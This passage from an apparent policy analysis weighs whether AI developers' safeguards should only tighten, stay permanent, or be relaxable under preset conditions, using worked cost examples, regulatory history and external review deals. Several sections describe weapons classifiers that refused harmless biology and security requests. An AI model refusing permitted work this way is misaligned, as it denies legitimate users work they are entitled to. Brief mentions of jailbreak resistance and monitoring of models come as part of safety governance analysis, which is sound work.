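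The claim that keeping a safeguard causes only a bounded loss also needs a time limit. A loss of 2 per period is small beside a disaster's loss of 30, but over 15 periods it adds up to 30, which is as much as the disaster and ten times its expected loss of 3. This comparison assumes that removing the safeguard creates a single chance of disaster. If each period without the safeguard brings a new chance of an attack, the expected loss grows as well, and the passage of time favours neither side. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the danger.

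A permanent safeguard on a single model ends when the developer retires that model, often within a few years, but a written requirement that applies to every later model has no natural end. The argument that permanent safeguards impose only a limited burden is therefore much stronger for keeping a classifier on an existing model than for freezing the text of a policy, even though the critics' complaints in 2026 were mostly about the text.

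Assuming that the possible loss is infinite doesn't justify permanent safeguards either. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, would outweigh any finite drawback of keeping them. But safeguards only reduce the risk, so the same reasoning would forbid releasing the model even with them. Collman and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they suspect an honest estimate would show that the developers should stop. Someone who thinks a model is safe enough to release with a classifier has already agreed to weigh a finite risk against a benefit, and has to judge the classifier the same way.

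Finally, the 1974 results concern acts that are themselves irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. The case for waiting is weaker for removing a classifier from a hosted model, because the developer can restore it.

### Tying the developer's hands

A commitment device is a way for people to limit their own future choices because they expect to be tempted. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's policy bound it to a mast in this way.

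A developer that finds its model dangerous has to delay it, restrict it or spend heavily on protecting it while its rivals carry on, so it has a commercial incentive to find the model less dangerous or the safeguard less necessary. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Karnofsky, who opposes rigid commitments. He writes that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, and he blames the pressure on the strictness of the old rule, an argument central to the case against one-way triggers. Even so, the pressure arose at a company with an unusually large number of employees who worry about these risks.

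Critics add that safety promises have a poor record. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who could recall only one exception to the pattern that AI companies break expensive safety promises as soon as they have to keep them. Yudkowsky is a partisan speaking from memory, and nobody has checked his claim against a full list. Some smaller cases are easier to verify. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first policy included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that the company had removed this promise by March 2025, before any pause was in prospect. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero.

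A series of small changes can undo a rule even if no single change looks serious. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect once Anthropic gave up fixed thresholds, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A rule against any loosening avoids this because even the first small change would visibly break it.

The rule also has to hold when it is hard to follow. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Anthropic's staff after the rewrite that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable. Habryka compares Anthropic's old promise to a website's promise never to share its users' private messages. If the website later shared them under a clause that lets it change its privacy policy at any time, users would reasonably feel deceived. Hubinger responded to similar criticism by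 saying that he had only described where the policy drew its lines, and had never said that the lines would not move.

Aysja mentions people who made career decisions because of the promise. Mowshowitz thinks that breaking it will make it harder for developers to coordinate with each other and with governments, because a company that goes first in the hope that others will follow has less influence if everyone expects it to turn back. Thomas, who supports the new policy, concedes that the early text and many employees' statements, including his own, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were.

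This is the strongest argument for the tighten-only position, and the earlier example shows roughly how far it extends. Suppose the developer waits and learns whether the model is dangerous, but then talks itself into removing the safeguard in some share of the dangerous cases. Each such mistake causes a net loss of 28, which is the loss of 30 minus the 2 saved. Allowing a review is then worth 1.8 − 0.1 × 28 × that share, so it is better than a permanent safeguard unless the developer gets more than about 64% of the dangerous cases wrong. If the loss is 300 instead of 30, the break-even point falls to about 6%. The calculation is the same if an honest developer relies on a test that misses the danger. A rule against ever relaxing safeguards is therefore defensible where the possible harm is enormous and the reviewers are even moderately biased or badly informed. For smaller harms, the rule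 is justified only if the reviewers are very unreliable.

The best reply is that a company can't bind itself this way alone, just as Ulysses needed a crew with orders to ignore him. A board that adopts a one-way rule can repeal it at the next meeting, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in less than three years. Such a policy holds because of the anger and embarrassment that follow when a company weakens it, and these do have some effect. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took him a year. He also reports that staff who wanted to change how the classifiers worked often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report, and he thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk. But these pressures slow a determined company without stopping it.

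A developer could reopen a rule unless someone else controlled changes to it, such as a legislature, a regulator or an outside body with a veto. Environmental law has rules of this kind against backsliding. Such rules would address the commercial pressure to relax safeguards, but they would also keep the people most likely to notice a mistaken requirement from correcting it. Thomas, explaining why Anthropic's early commitments failed, writes that specifying sharp thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard. He takes some comfort in the fact that the commitments were voluntary, so the companies that tried them had not locked themselves into bad regulation.

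## The case that one-way tightening is a defect

Thomas was relieved that developers could still drop commitments that turned out badly, but Karnofsky thinks rigid commitments do damage long before anyone drops them. His February 2026 post is the fullest case against one-way rules for AI, although it covers rigid commitments in general, not only triggers that never reset.

He has a stake in the argument, because the post defends a rewrite he led. That rewrite replaced an implied promise to pause with public goals and regular risk reports. But he is also criticising his own earlier work, since in 2023 he helped METR propose commitments of the kind he now regrets.

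### What rigid rules do inside a company

Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can "per unit of business pain". He thinks a burdensome rule that adds little protection makes people less safe in the end, and he says his reason isn't that he values profit for its own sake. Such a rule takes up the time of the employees who care most about safety, because they usually do the work it creates. Colleagues who find it unreasonable follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and some of them come to resent safety policies altogether.

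Karnofsky gives security as an example. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard led the company to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so such limits make them slow to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it had to stop sophisticated employees who already had access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the new limits.

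In his other main example, by contrast, he believes the policy made Anthropic's models better at resisting jailbreaks on weapons questions. This took work from many teams that had other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live systems and keep running costs low, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests failed, decided on exemptions, and worked with the outside platforms that offer Claude. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting all this done, though he isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort.

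He concludes that a good target is ambitious but achievable, and that Anthropic based its higher standards on abstract views of what would make the risk low, without checking whether anyone could meet them. But a safeguard that a developer already runs successfully is achievable, so much of his case doesn't count against making it permanent.

### Pressure on the findings

Karnofsky's more serious charge is that harsh consequences distort the findings that trigger them. Anthropic's old policy had higher thresholds for models that could help state weapons programmes or automate AI research. People at the company generally understood that a model past either threshold would need protection against state-backed attackers. The leadership saw a reasonable chance that a model would pass one within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development,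 possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have more or less stopped the company, and he expected little public benefit because its rivals would have carried on. This created the pressure he reports, which affected judgements about both what the models could do and whether the company's protections were on track to be strong enough. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, and note that it could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

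Karnofsky doesn't cite any finding that came out wrong, so his account is evidence of pressure but not yet of distortion. Anthropic's history does fit his explanation, though. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on doubt alone, and those protections were demanding but achievable. The pressure he describes arose at Anthropic under the same policy, but it concerned thresholds that required a halt. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the size of the consequence matters a good deal.

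Uncertain evidence makes this worse. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone", in which a developer can't show that the risk is low but also can't convince anyone else that it is high. He expects companies to spend a long time there. In METR's 2023 proposal, a company pushed onwards by reckless rivals would announce an immediate danger of catastrophe and call for government action. Karnofsky now thinks that a company that paused in the grey zone to warn of danger would appear to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

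The pressure comes from the burden that follows a positive finding, and permanence multiplies that burden. A three-month halt would also have created pressure, and a permanent safeguard that imposed almost no burden would create hardly any.

### How permanence can discourage a trigger

An example with invented numbers shows how much permanence could add to a safeguard's cost. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit at the end of each year, and the developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, giving later costs less weight. In today's terms, a permanent safeguard then costs 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 units. One that ends after two years costs 1/1.1 + 1/1.21, or about 1.74 units, so the permanent one costs nearly six times as much.

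Suppose also that a dangerous model would do 20 units of harm a year and that the safeguard would prevent all of it. A manager who looks only two years ahead counts 20 × 1.74 ≈ 35 units of avoided harm if the model is dangerous. For her, the two-year safeguard is worth adding if the chance of danger is above 1.74 ÷ 35, or about 5%, and the permanent one only if it is above 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%. If she thinks the chance is 15%, she will add the two-year safeguard but not the permanent one.

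Defenders of permanent safeguards can reply that she wrongly counts the cost for ever but the benefit for only two years. If the model stays dangerous, the safeguard prevents harm for as long as it costs money. Avoiding that harm is then worth 200 units, and the required probability falls back to 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

The reply works if nobody will learn anything more. But suppose the developer will know after two years whether the model is dangerous. It can leave the safeguard off until then and add it only if the model is dangerous. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, adding the permanent safeguard now is worth 200p − 10. Waiting is worth about 157p, because the developer loses the first two years of protection but never adds a safeguard it doesn't need. Adding the safeguard now is better only if p is above about 23%, even for a developer that counts all the harm.

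| What the decision-maker assumes | Chance of danger needed to add a safeguard that can end after two years | Chance of danger needed to add a permanent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only two years of avoided harm | 5% | 29% |
| Counts all avoided harm and will learn nothing more | 5% | 5% |
| Counts all avoided harm and will know the truth after two years | 5% | 23% |

The option-value argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry also counts against tighten-only rules. Under such a rule, nobody can undo the addition of a safeguard, so the reasoning that favours delay in removing a safeguard also favours delay in adding one.

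Permanence discourages triggering a safeguard most when the harm is moderate compared with the cost and the requirement applies to every later model. If the yearly harm is 1,000 times the safeguard's yearly cost, the 5% and 29% in the first row become 0.1% and 0.6%, and any serious suspicion is enough for either kind of safeguard. If the safeguard applies only to a single model that the developer will retire in three years, permanence raises the chance of danger the manager would need only from 5% to 7%.

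A similar reluctance can arise earlier, when a company first writes its rules. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original policy if he had expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable. If others who write these policies think the same way, one-way rules lead companies to promise less, and outsiders never see the commitments that companies decided not to make.

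### The regulatory ratchet

Scholars of government have complained about one-way tightening for decades. For *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan (1981) interviewed business executives, agency officials and field inspectors, and described a "ratchet effect" in which agencies find it much easier to add regulations than to remove them. They attributed this more to caution than to zeal, since officials stay out of trouble by sticking to existing rules. They also argued that inflexible enforcement discourages responsible behaviour and breeds resistance, much as Karnofsky fears.

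In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in the growth of the United States government. During the world wars and the Great Depression, the government took on new powers over the economy. It gave up many of them afterwards, but it usually stayed larger than it would have been at its earlier rate of growth. New agencies and legal precedents outlasted the emergencies. Higgs put more weight on how living under the wider powers changed people's ideas about what a government could and should do.

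Higgs also thought that governments expand their powers in a crisis partly to hide what their policies cost. Conscription, for example, lets an army pay soldiers less than the market wage, so the conscripts bear part of the cost, which never appears in the budget. Blocking classifiers are somewhat similar, because a biologist who gets no useful answer loses time, and that loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

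*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a recurring pattern in finance in which a crisis leads to ready-made rules that fit the problem poorly, and the American system of checks and balances then makes those rules very hard to repeal. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, uses American health care to explain why repeal so often fails. The people a rule harms are scattered, and most don't know how it affects them, so they rarely fight it. The people who benefit are better organised, and the officials who adopted the rule defend it. If the rule causes new problems, people usually ask for another rule. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation*, federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year, seldom remove old ones, and have built up more than 175,000 pages of regulations.

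Not everyone accepts that rules only accumulate. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that if people tighten rules after every disaster but never loosen them after a long quiet spell, they might as well adopt the strictest version today, because they will end up with it anyway. It accepts his logic but disputes his facts. Special interests get rules weakened, some administrations enforce them less than others, and technology changes until an unchanged rule covers little. One of its examples is finance, where the "iron law" is supposed to hold. Both accounts could be right if the number of rules grows while their practical effect rises and falls.

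Hanson's logic does apply to a trigger that can't be reversed, and repeated testing makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer assesses a safe family of models 20 times, and each assessment has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and under a one-way rule a single false alarm imposes the safeguard permanently. A developer that never re-examines its alarms is therefore likely to end up with too many safeguards, although Collman and colleagues showed how a developer that re-examines only its alarms ends up with too few.

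The literature on government is a poor guide, however, to whether AI developers' voluntary policies will only tighten. Lee's explanation depends on rule-makers bearing little of the burden of their rules and on the beneficiaries being well organised. A developer writes its own framework and gives up sales and computing power to follow it, and the framework protects the general public, most of whom have never heard of it. The incentives therefore favour loosening, and the frequent revisions to Anthropic's policy fit that better than they fit one-way tightening. The literature's warning applies more strongly to safeguards that a legislature writes into law, because the legislature wouldn't bear the burden.

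### What safeguards cost legitimate users

A permanent safeguard is a greater burden if it often blocks harmless work. For the public as a whole, the measured rates of such blocking are low. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version of the company's weapons classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a design that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing used by that paper's baseline classifier. Some other safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring of training, still require far more resources.

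An average refusal rate across all users doesn't show which users are refused most. If, hypothetically, one request in 100 concerned biology and all of the extra refusals in the 2025 figure fell on those requests, biologists would see 38% of their questions refused. Fable 5's first biology classifier showed that refusals can be concentrated this way in practice.

Security researchers had a similar problem before Fable 5.1, when defenders without vetted access had to find vulnerabilities in their own systems some other way. This counts against the claim that an unnecessary safeguard only wastes money and inconveniences users. If blocking defenders leaves more software unpatched, or blocking biologists slows work on a vaccine, the safeguard adds to the danger it was meant to reduce. The published figures measure requests and computing power, but not how much research users lost or delayed.

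The Fable 5 case also suggests what a strict one-way rule would have done. Unable to narrow its overly broad classifier after launch, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or leave biologists with a weaker model indefinitely. It might also have started with a narrower, less cautious classifier. Developers can be more willing to start with a broad safeguard if they are free to loosen it later.

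However, falling costs weaken the calculation about permanent safeguards, which assumed a constant annual cost. If the safeguard's cost halved each year, the permanent version would cost only about 26% more than the two-year one, and developers would have much less reason to avoid triggering it. But a developer gets these savings only if the rule lets it replace an old classifier with a cheaper one that protects just as well. A one-way rule allows that if it applies to the level of protection, but one that applied to a particular classifier would have kept the expensive 2025 version in use.

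### Freedom to do nothing

Defenders of rigid rules answer that a company with the discretion to do the right thing can also use it to do nothing. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's new policy requires the company to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals but doesn't require either to be any good. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as a move from specific commitments to aspirational goals. Failure is harder to see under such goals because a company can miss them without breaking a promise.

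Karnofsky is relying on embarrassment to hold companies to their published goals. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, and staff who miss a goal to face annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He also argues that a company with no real interest in safety would abandon a rigid promise as soon as keeping it became a burden, so the promise would have achieved little anyway. External review would be a stronger check, but the policy requires it only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky would have preferred a somewhat lower threshold, and says Anthropic aims to start regular reviews sooner.

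Bardach and Kagan only partly support his argument. They criticised inflexible enforcement, but they also found direct regulation much more effective than mandatory disclosure, which the new policy relies on heavily. To reduce rigidity, they proposed giving regulators some discretion in applying the rules, but under a voluntary policy the AI company being regulated holds that discretion.

Karnofsky's best example of a policy that worked also comes from the old, stricter system. The effort to resist jailbreaks was made under a rule requiring specific protections once Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. He thinks it succeeded because the goal was public and had the leadership's support, and that the threat of a halt did little. But the public goal and the threat were both in place, so the episode can't show whether the goal would have been enough without the threat.

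## The case for relaxation under conditions fixed in advance

Some critics of the 2026 rewrite want a strong presumption against loosening, while Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits. Under a middle position, a developer may relax a safeguard only on stronger evidence than it needed to add the safeguard, and only under conditions it wrote down before it had a reason to use them.

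On paper, this adds little to what developers already publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls promises to add safeguards "if-then commitments", and the middle position adds a matching commitment to relax them. For example, a developer might promise to remove a classifier if a trial of a stated size finds less than a stated amount of uplift.

OpenAI set roughly this kind of condition for rivals' releases in section 4.3 of its framework, and Anthropic set one for trusted users in its 2025 policy. Neither company has set conditions for every reason it might have to relax a safeguard. Conditions fixed in advance can still be controversial. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the company published it.

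### Five grounds for relaxing a safeguard

A developer could argue that its original finding was wrong, either because the model never had the dangerous ability or because the ability helps real attackers less than the developer feared. Another low test score wouldn't be enough. A convincing study would address the specific doubt that led to the safeguard, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and participants with good reason to try hard. The developer would also state beforehand how much uplift it could accept, and the top of the study's margin of error would have to fall below that figure. Whether any real study can meet this standard is disputed.

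Another ground for relaxing a safeguard is that a better one has replaced it. The developer can concede that the model is dangerous and only has to show that protection hasn't dropped. The natural way to show this is to test both safeguards against the same attacks, including attacks by people who have practised on neither. OpenAI already asks its staff to choose a way of measuring each safeguard's effectiveness and a minimum score, so they have scores to compare.

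The comparison has to cover all the protections together. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. One attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the developer drops one layer as redundant, one in 100 gets through, ten times as many, even though each remaining layer still stops 90% of attacks.

A developer can also relax a safeguard for vetted users, on the ground that they won't misuse the model. The users' qualifications are only part of the evidence for that claim. The developer could also submit fake applications and count how many succeed, check how often approved users share their accounts or have them stolen, and measure how quickly it can detect misuse and cut off access.

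The fourth ground is that society's defences have improved. A developer citing a new vaccine would need to know how many people could get it and how soon, and one citing a software patch would need to know what share of vulnerable computers have it, because the invention alone doesn't establish that defences have improved. The defence must also work against the attack in the threat model, since a vaccine for a known disease may do nothing against a new one.

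The last ground for relaxation is that attackers can already get an equally capable model without safeguards. To show this, the developer would have to test the other model itself, try as hard to draw out its abilities as it did with its own model, and confirm that the other model's safeguards are missing or easy to get round. OpenAI's advisory group already reviews other developers' models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds, but it relies on public evidence about their safeguards, which may be limited. Even good evidence would not settle whether a rival's release, or a better defence, justifies weaker safeguards.

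These grounds also differ in how long they last. If a finding was wrong, the correction should hold unless someone discovers a new way to draw out the model's abilities. But approved users can change jobs, vaccine stocks can run down, and a rival can withdraw its model or add safeguards. A relaxation that depends on such a fact should end when the fact is no longer true.

### Why removal should need stronger evidence

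Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that can pay to enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves unpredictably. He found that the firm should use two trigger prices. It should enter only when the price is above its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leave only when the price is below its running cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the two triggers, a firm outside the market stays out and a firm inside stays in. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the right choice depends on past choices as well as present conditions.

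A developer faces a similar problem, except that the expected harm a safeguard prevents takes the place of the price. In an example with invented numbers, a safeguard costs 2 units a year to run, and a dangerous model without it does 100 units of harm a year. Installing the safeguard costs the equivalent of 1 unit a year. Removing it causes a loss equivalent to 1.5 units a year, because the developer may have to rebuild it and may be slow to notice that removal was a mistake.

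If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguard prevents 100p units of expected harm a year. The two triggers are then:

- add the safeguard if p is above (2 + 1) ÷ 100 = 3%
- remove it if p is below (2 − 1.5) ÷ 100 = 0.5%

Between 0.5% and 3%, a developer should neither add nor remove the safeguard. At 1%, a developer without the safeguard shouldn't add it, because it would pay 3 units to prevent 1 unit of expected harm. A developer that already has the safeguard should keep it, because removing it would save a net 0.5 units but add 1 unit of expected harm. Two developers with the same evidence about equally capable models can therefore both be right to make different decisions.

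"Never remove" is the correct rule exactly when removal costs at least as much as it saves, which is 2 units a year here. The removal trigger is then zero or less, and the probability of danger can't fall below that. A developer considering publishing a model's weights may be in this situation.

| Case | Add if the probability of danger is above | Remove if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3% | 0.5% |
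| Removal costs only 0.2, because the developer can switch a hosted classifier back on | 3% | 1.8% |
| Running cost falls from 2 to 0.5 | 1.5% | Never |
| Harm is 10,000 a year instead of 100 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| Removal costs 2 or more, as it may for published weights | 3% | Never |

The bar for removing a safeguard should therefore be much lower than the bar for adding one if a mistake is hard to reverse, but only somewhat lower if the developer can correct it quickly. Removing a safeguard that imposes little burden is also not worth much effort. The case for allowing removal is strongest for burdensome measures, such as the monitoring of training that Constantin described.

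These simple formulas probably put the triggers too close together. Dixit's triggers lie further apart than running and switching costs alone would imply, because a firm that waits can learn where the price is going. He found a significant gap even when switching costs were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends this kind of analysis to a wider range of assumptions and finds that the gap tends to widen as those costs grow. It also finds that well-established firms become more likely to leave when changes in conditions last longer. By analogy, a developer should be more willing to remove a safeguard because of a corrected finding than because of a rival's release that may not stay available.

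With a wide gap, a developer that waits to learn more before adding a safeguard may leave a dangerous model unprotected. Preparing early can reduce this problem. OpenAI, for example, starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding. If a developer has already paid the whole installation cost by the time it decides, the trigger for adding the safeguard falls from 3% to 2%.

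The example also treats the cost of removal as fixed, although the developer only has to rebuild the safeguard if removing it was a mistake. As the evidence that the model is harmless improves, the expected cost should shrink too. Never removing the safeguard is therefore right only if some serious doubt will remain whatever the tests find. This is plausible for a model with published weights, because strangers can retrain it in ways its testers didn't try.

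### Ways to build in an exit

A rule about when to remove a safeguard has little effect unless someone has to apply it. An expiry date is one way to ensure this. The most detailed treatment is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which discusses AI chips with a secure processor that enforces agreed rules about how people may use them. Each version of the rules would last for a limited time, such as three months. If the owner didn't install a new version by then, the chip would lock down or fall back to a stricter basic set of rules.

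A developer that borrowed this idea could let either the safeguard or the permission to relax it expire. Letting the permission expire is safer, because forgetting to renew it restores the protection instead of reducing it. This also suits relaxations that depend on vetted users or a rival's model, because the developer must keep showing that those conditions hold.

The weakness of expiry is that it gives power to whoever can refuse a renewal. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a group of major states must all sign any new rules. One of them could refuse to sign, let everyone's chips lock down, and demand concessions. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But if an extension needs too few signatures, some states might agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres.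 Within a company, the more likely problem is that staff who must renew the same permission every three months stop reading the evidence.

Scheduled review is gentler, since nothing changes automatically if the reviewers are late. That is also its main weakness, because a busy company can postpone the review or approve the existing arrangement without much thought. A framework could at least require reviewers to answer each time whether the safeguard is too weak and whether it is still necessary. Requiring both answers would address Collman and colleagues' complaint that developers re-examine alarms but not missed dangers.

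Outside approval deals more directly with the developer's commercial interest. Its effect depends largely on how many approvers there are and what needs their consent. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approver must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to accept risk effectively sets the level of protection. Requiring unanimity for relaxations instead lets the most cautious approver set it, which suits a developer that worries more about removing a safeguard too early than about keeping it too long.

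AI developers have so far given outsiders the power to assess, which is weaker than the power to approve. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as a first phase. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees.

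Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announced terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These protections are useful to an honest assessor, but the assessments deal first with training and internal use, so they wouldn't directly test a proposal to loosen a public biology classifier.

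A safety case would give outside reviewers a specific argument to examine. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that a system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer argues otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the middle position requires. The developer also has to state the conditions under which the argument holds. In one of their sketches, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the tools people build around the model. Once the improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case. A similar clause in a decision to relax a safeguard would reopen that decision without anyone having to admit a mistake.

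However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think safety cases create false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case aims for less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test of a model could measure a probability that small, so a case that a model meets this target would rest heavily on judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

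A developer can also loosen a safeguard gradually and keep the option to restore it. OpenAI's staged safety reviews are a version of this. The company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring at first, and more on the model's own good behaviour and product controls as access widens. The reviews can evidently delay a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as one model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

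Relaxing safeguards gradually can miss severe misuse because such misuse is rare. Suppose one user in a million each year would use a looser version of a model to attempt a serious attack. If the developer tries that version on 10,000 users for a month, the chance that the trial will include such an attempt is less than 1 in 1,000. A month without one is therefore almost no evidence that the risk of severe misuse is low. The developer can learn more by paying people to attack the model and checking how often harmful requests get through. It should also decide in advance what result would make it restore the safeguard, and judge the total loosening since the last full review rather than each step alone.

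The least demanding design requires the developer to explain each change. Karnofsky found that the prospect of explaining changes discouraged some staff from weakening Anthropic's classifiers. But a developer can publish a poor explanation and go ahead anyway. A full explanation of what a filter no longer blocks could also help attackers, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its safety disclosures for reasons like this. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether details were withheld to protect the public or the company.

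### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also consider the reverse of a one-way trigger, a chip whose rules can only become more permissive. They call this a ratchet, although the regulatory ratchet only tightens rules. Makers could build it fairly easily by never forcing owners to update their chips, since owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Buyers would like this because nobody could later impose abusive rules on hardware they already owned.

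The two researchers think a rule that only allows restrictions to be loosened would be unreasonable in many cases. It is often better to start with fairly permissive rules and add restrictions if evidence confirms a danger, which such a rule would prevent. It would also prevent anyone from forcing owners to fix a security flaw in the original software.

They describe one situation in which a limit that can be loosened but never tightened could make sense. A major incident convinces everyone that advanced AI is dangerous, but nobody knows how dangerous. Governments then forbid all computing jobs above a moderate size on the new chips and add exceptions as they learn which kinds are safe. This would be less drastic than it sounds, because the rules would at first exclude almost all the world's existing chips. The approach could still fail if better algorithms later made smaller jobs dangerous,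 since nobody could lower the size limit.

A rule that can only be loosened is safe if it starts out at least as strict as anyone will ever need, while a rule that can only be tightened avoids unnecessary burdens if it starts out no stricter than anyone will ever need and nobody later tightens it by mistake. Developers can seldom be confident that a rule meets either starting condition. Anthropic didn't need that confidence when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, because it could still tighten the classifier again.

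### Exits that are too loose or too strict

People who favour permanent safeguards can object that a company under commercial pressure will set conditions for relaxing them that are easy to meet. OpenAI's undefined phrase "meaningfully increase" is an example of this danger. A number would be harder to reinterpret, but the company could still change it. One answer is to apply any change in the conditions only to safeguards the company adds afterwards, so that it can't change the conditions for safeguards it already wants to relax.

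Conditions for relaxing a safeguard are probably as hard to specify years in advance as Thomas found thresholds to be. A developer could instead write them when it adds the safeguard, since it then knows which test result raised concern and what evidence would resolve it. But by then it also knows how burdensome the safeguard will be, and is more tempted to set lenient conditions. Outside approval is probably most valuable at this point.

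Fixed conditions are also worth having only if they reduce mistakes by enough. In the earlier example of a biased reviewer, a permanent safeguard was better for the larger harm if the developer misjudged more than about 6% of dangerous cases. Numerical conditions and independent assessors should lower the error rate, but nobody has measured whether they would bring it below that level.

Critics of one-way rules have the opposite worry, that a developer or regulator will set a condition so strict that no model can ever meet it. Suppose a developer promises to remove a biology classifier only if a trial shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of novices using the model can complete a certain laboratory task. Even if every novice failed, the trial would need about 300 participants, because with a true success rate of 1%, the chance that 299 novices would all fail is about 5% (0.99²⁹⁹).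 If even one succeeded, a trial of that size would not meet the condition. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would pass only about 22% of the time.

A developer can do this calculation before it adopts the condition, and publish the chances that a dangerous model and a safe model would each pass. If a safe model has only a tiny chance of passing, the safeguard is effectively permanent. Managers will treat it that way, and they will again be reluctant to add safeguards.

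For the most severe dangers, even a well-written condition may be impossible to apply. If the harm is 10,000 units a year, the developer has to distinguish a 0.03% probability of danger from a 0.005% one, and no current test is likely to be that precise. The middle position would then work much like a tighten-only rule whenever a developer claimed its original finding was wrong. The developer could still replace a safeguard with a better one or give vetted users more access, because neither step requires showing that the model is harmless.

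## Whether evidence of dangerous capability can be overturned

The three positions differ first on the factual question of whether later evidence can show that a trigger was a mistake. The answer depends largely on whether testers had seen the dangerous capability or the developer merely couldn't rule it out.

Overturning a finding based on a demonstration of dangerous capability requires showing that the demonstration was misleading, for instance because the model had memorised the answers. The best-documented case suggests that a finding based on doubt is no easier to overturn, even though the developer has only said that it doesn't know whether the model has the capability.

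### The provisional safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In early 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its weapons threshold for the default ASL-2 protections to suffice. But because progress was fast, it decided to launch its next top model under ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed those protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wanted to have the protections working before they became necessary and to start finding their faults early.

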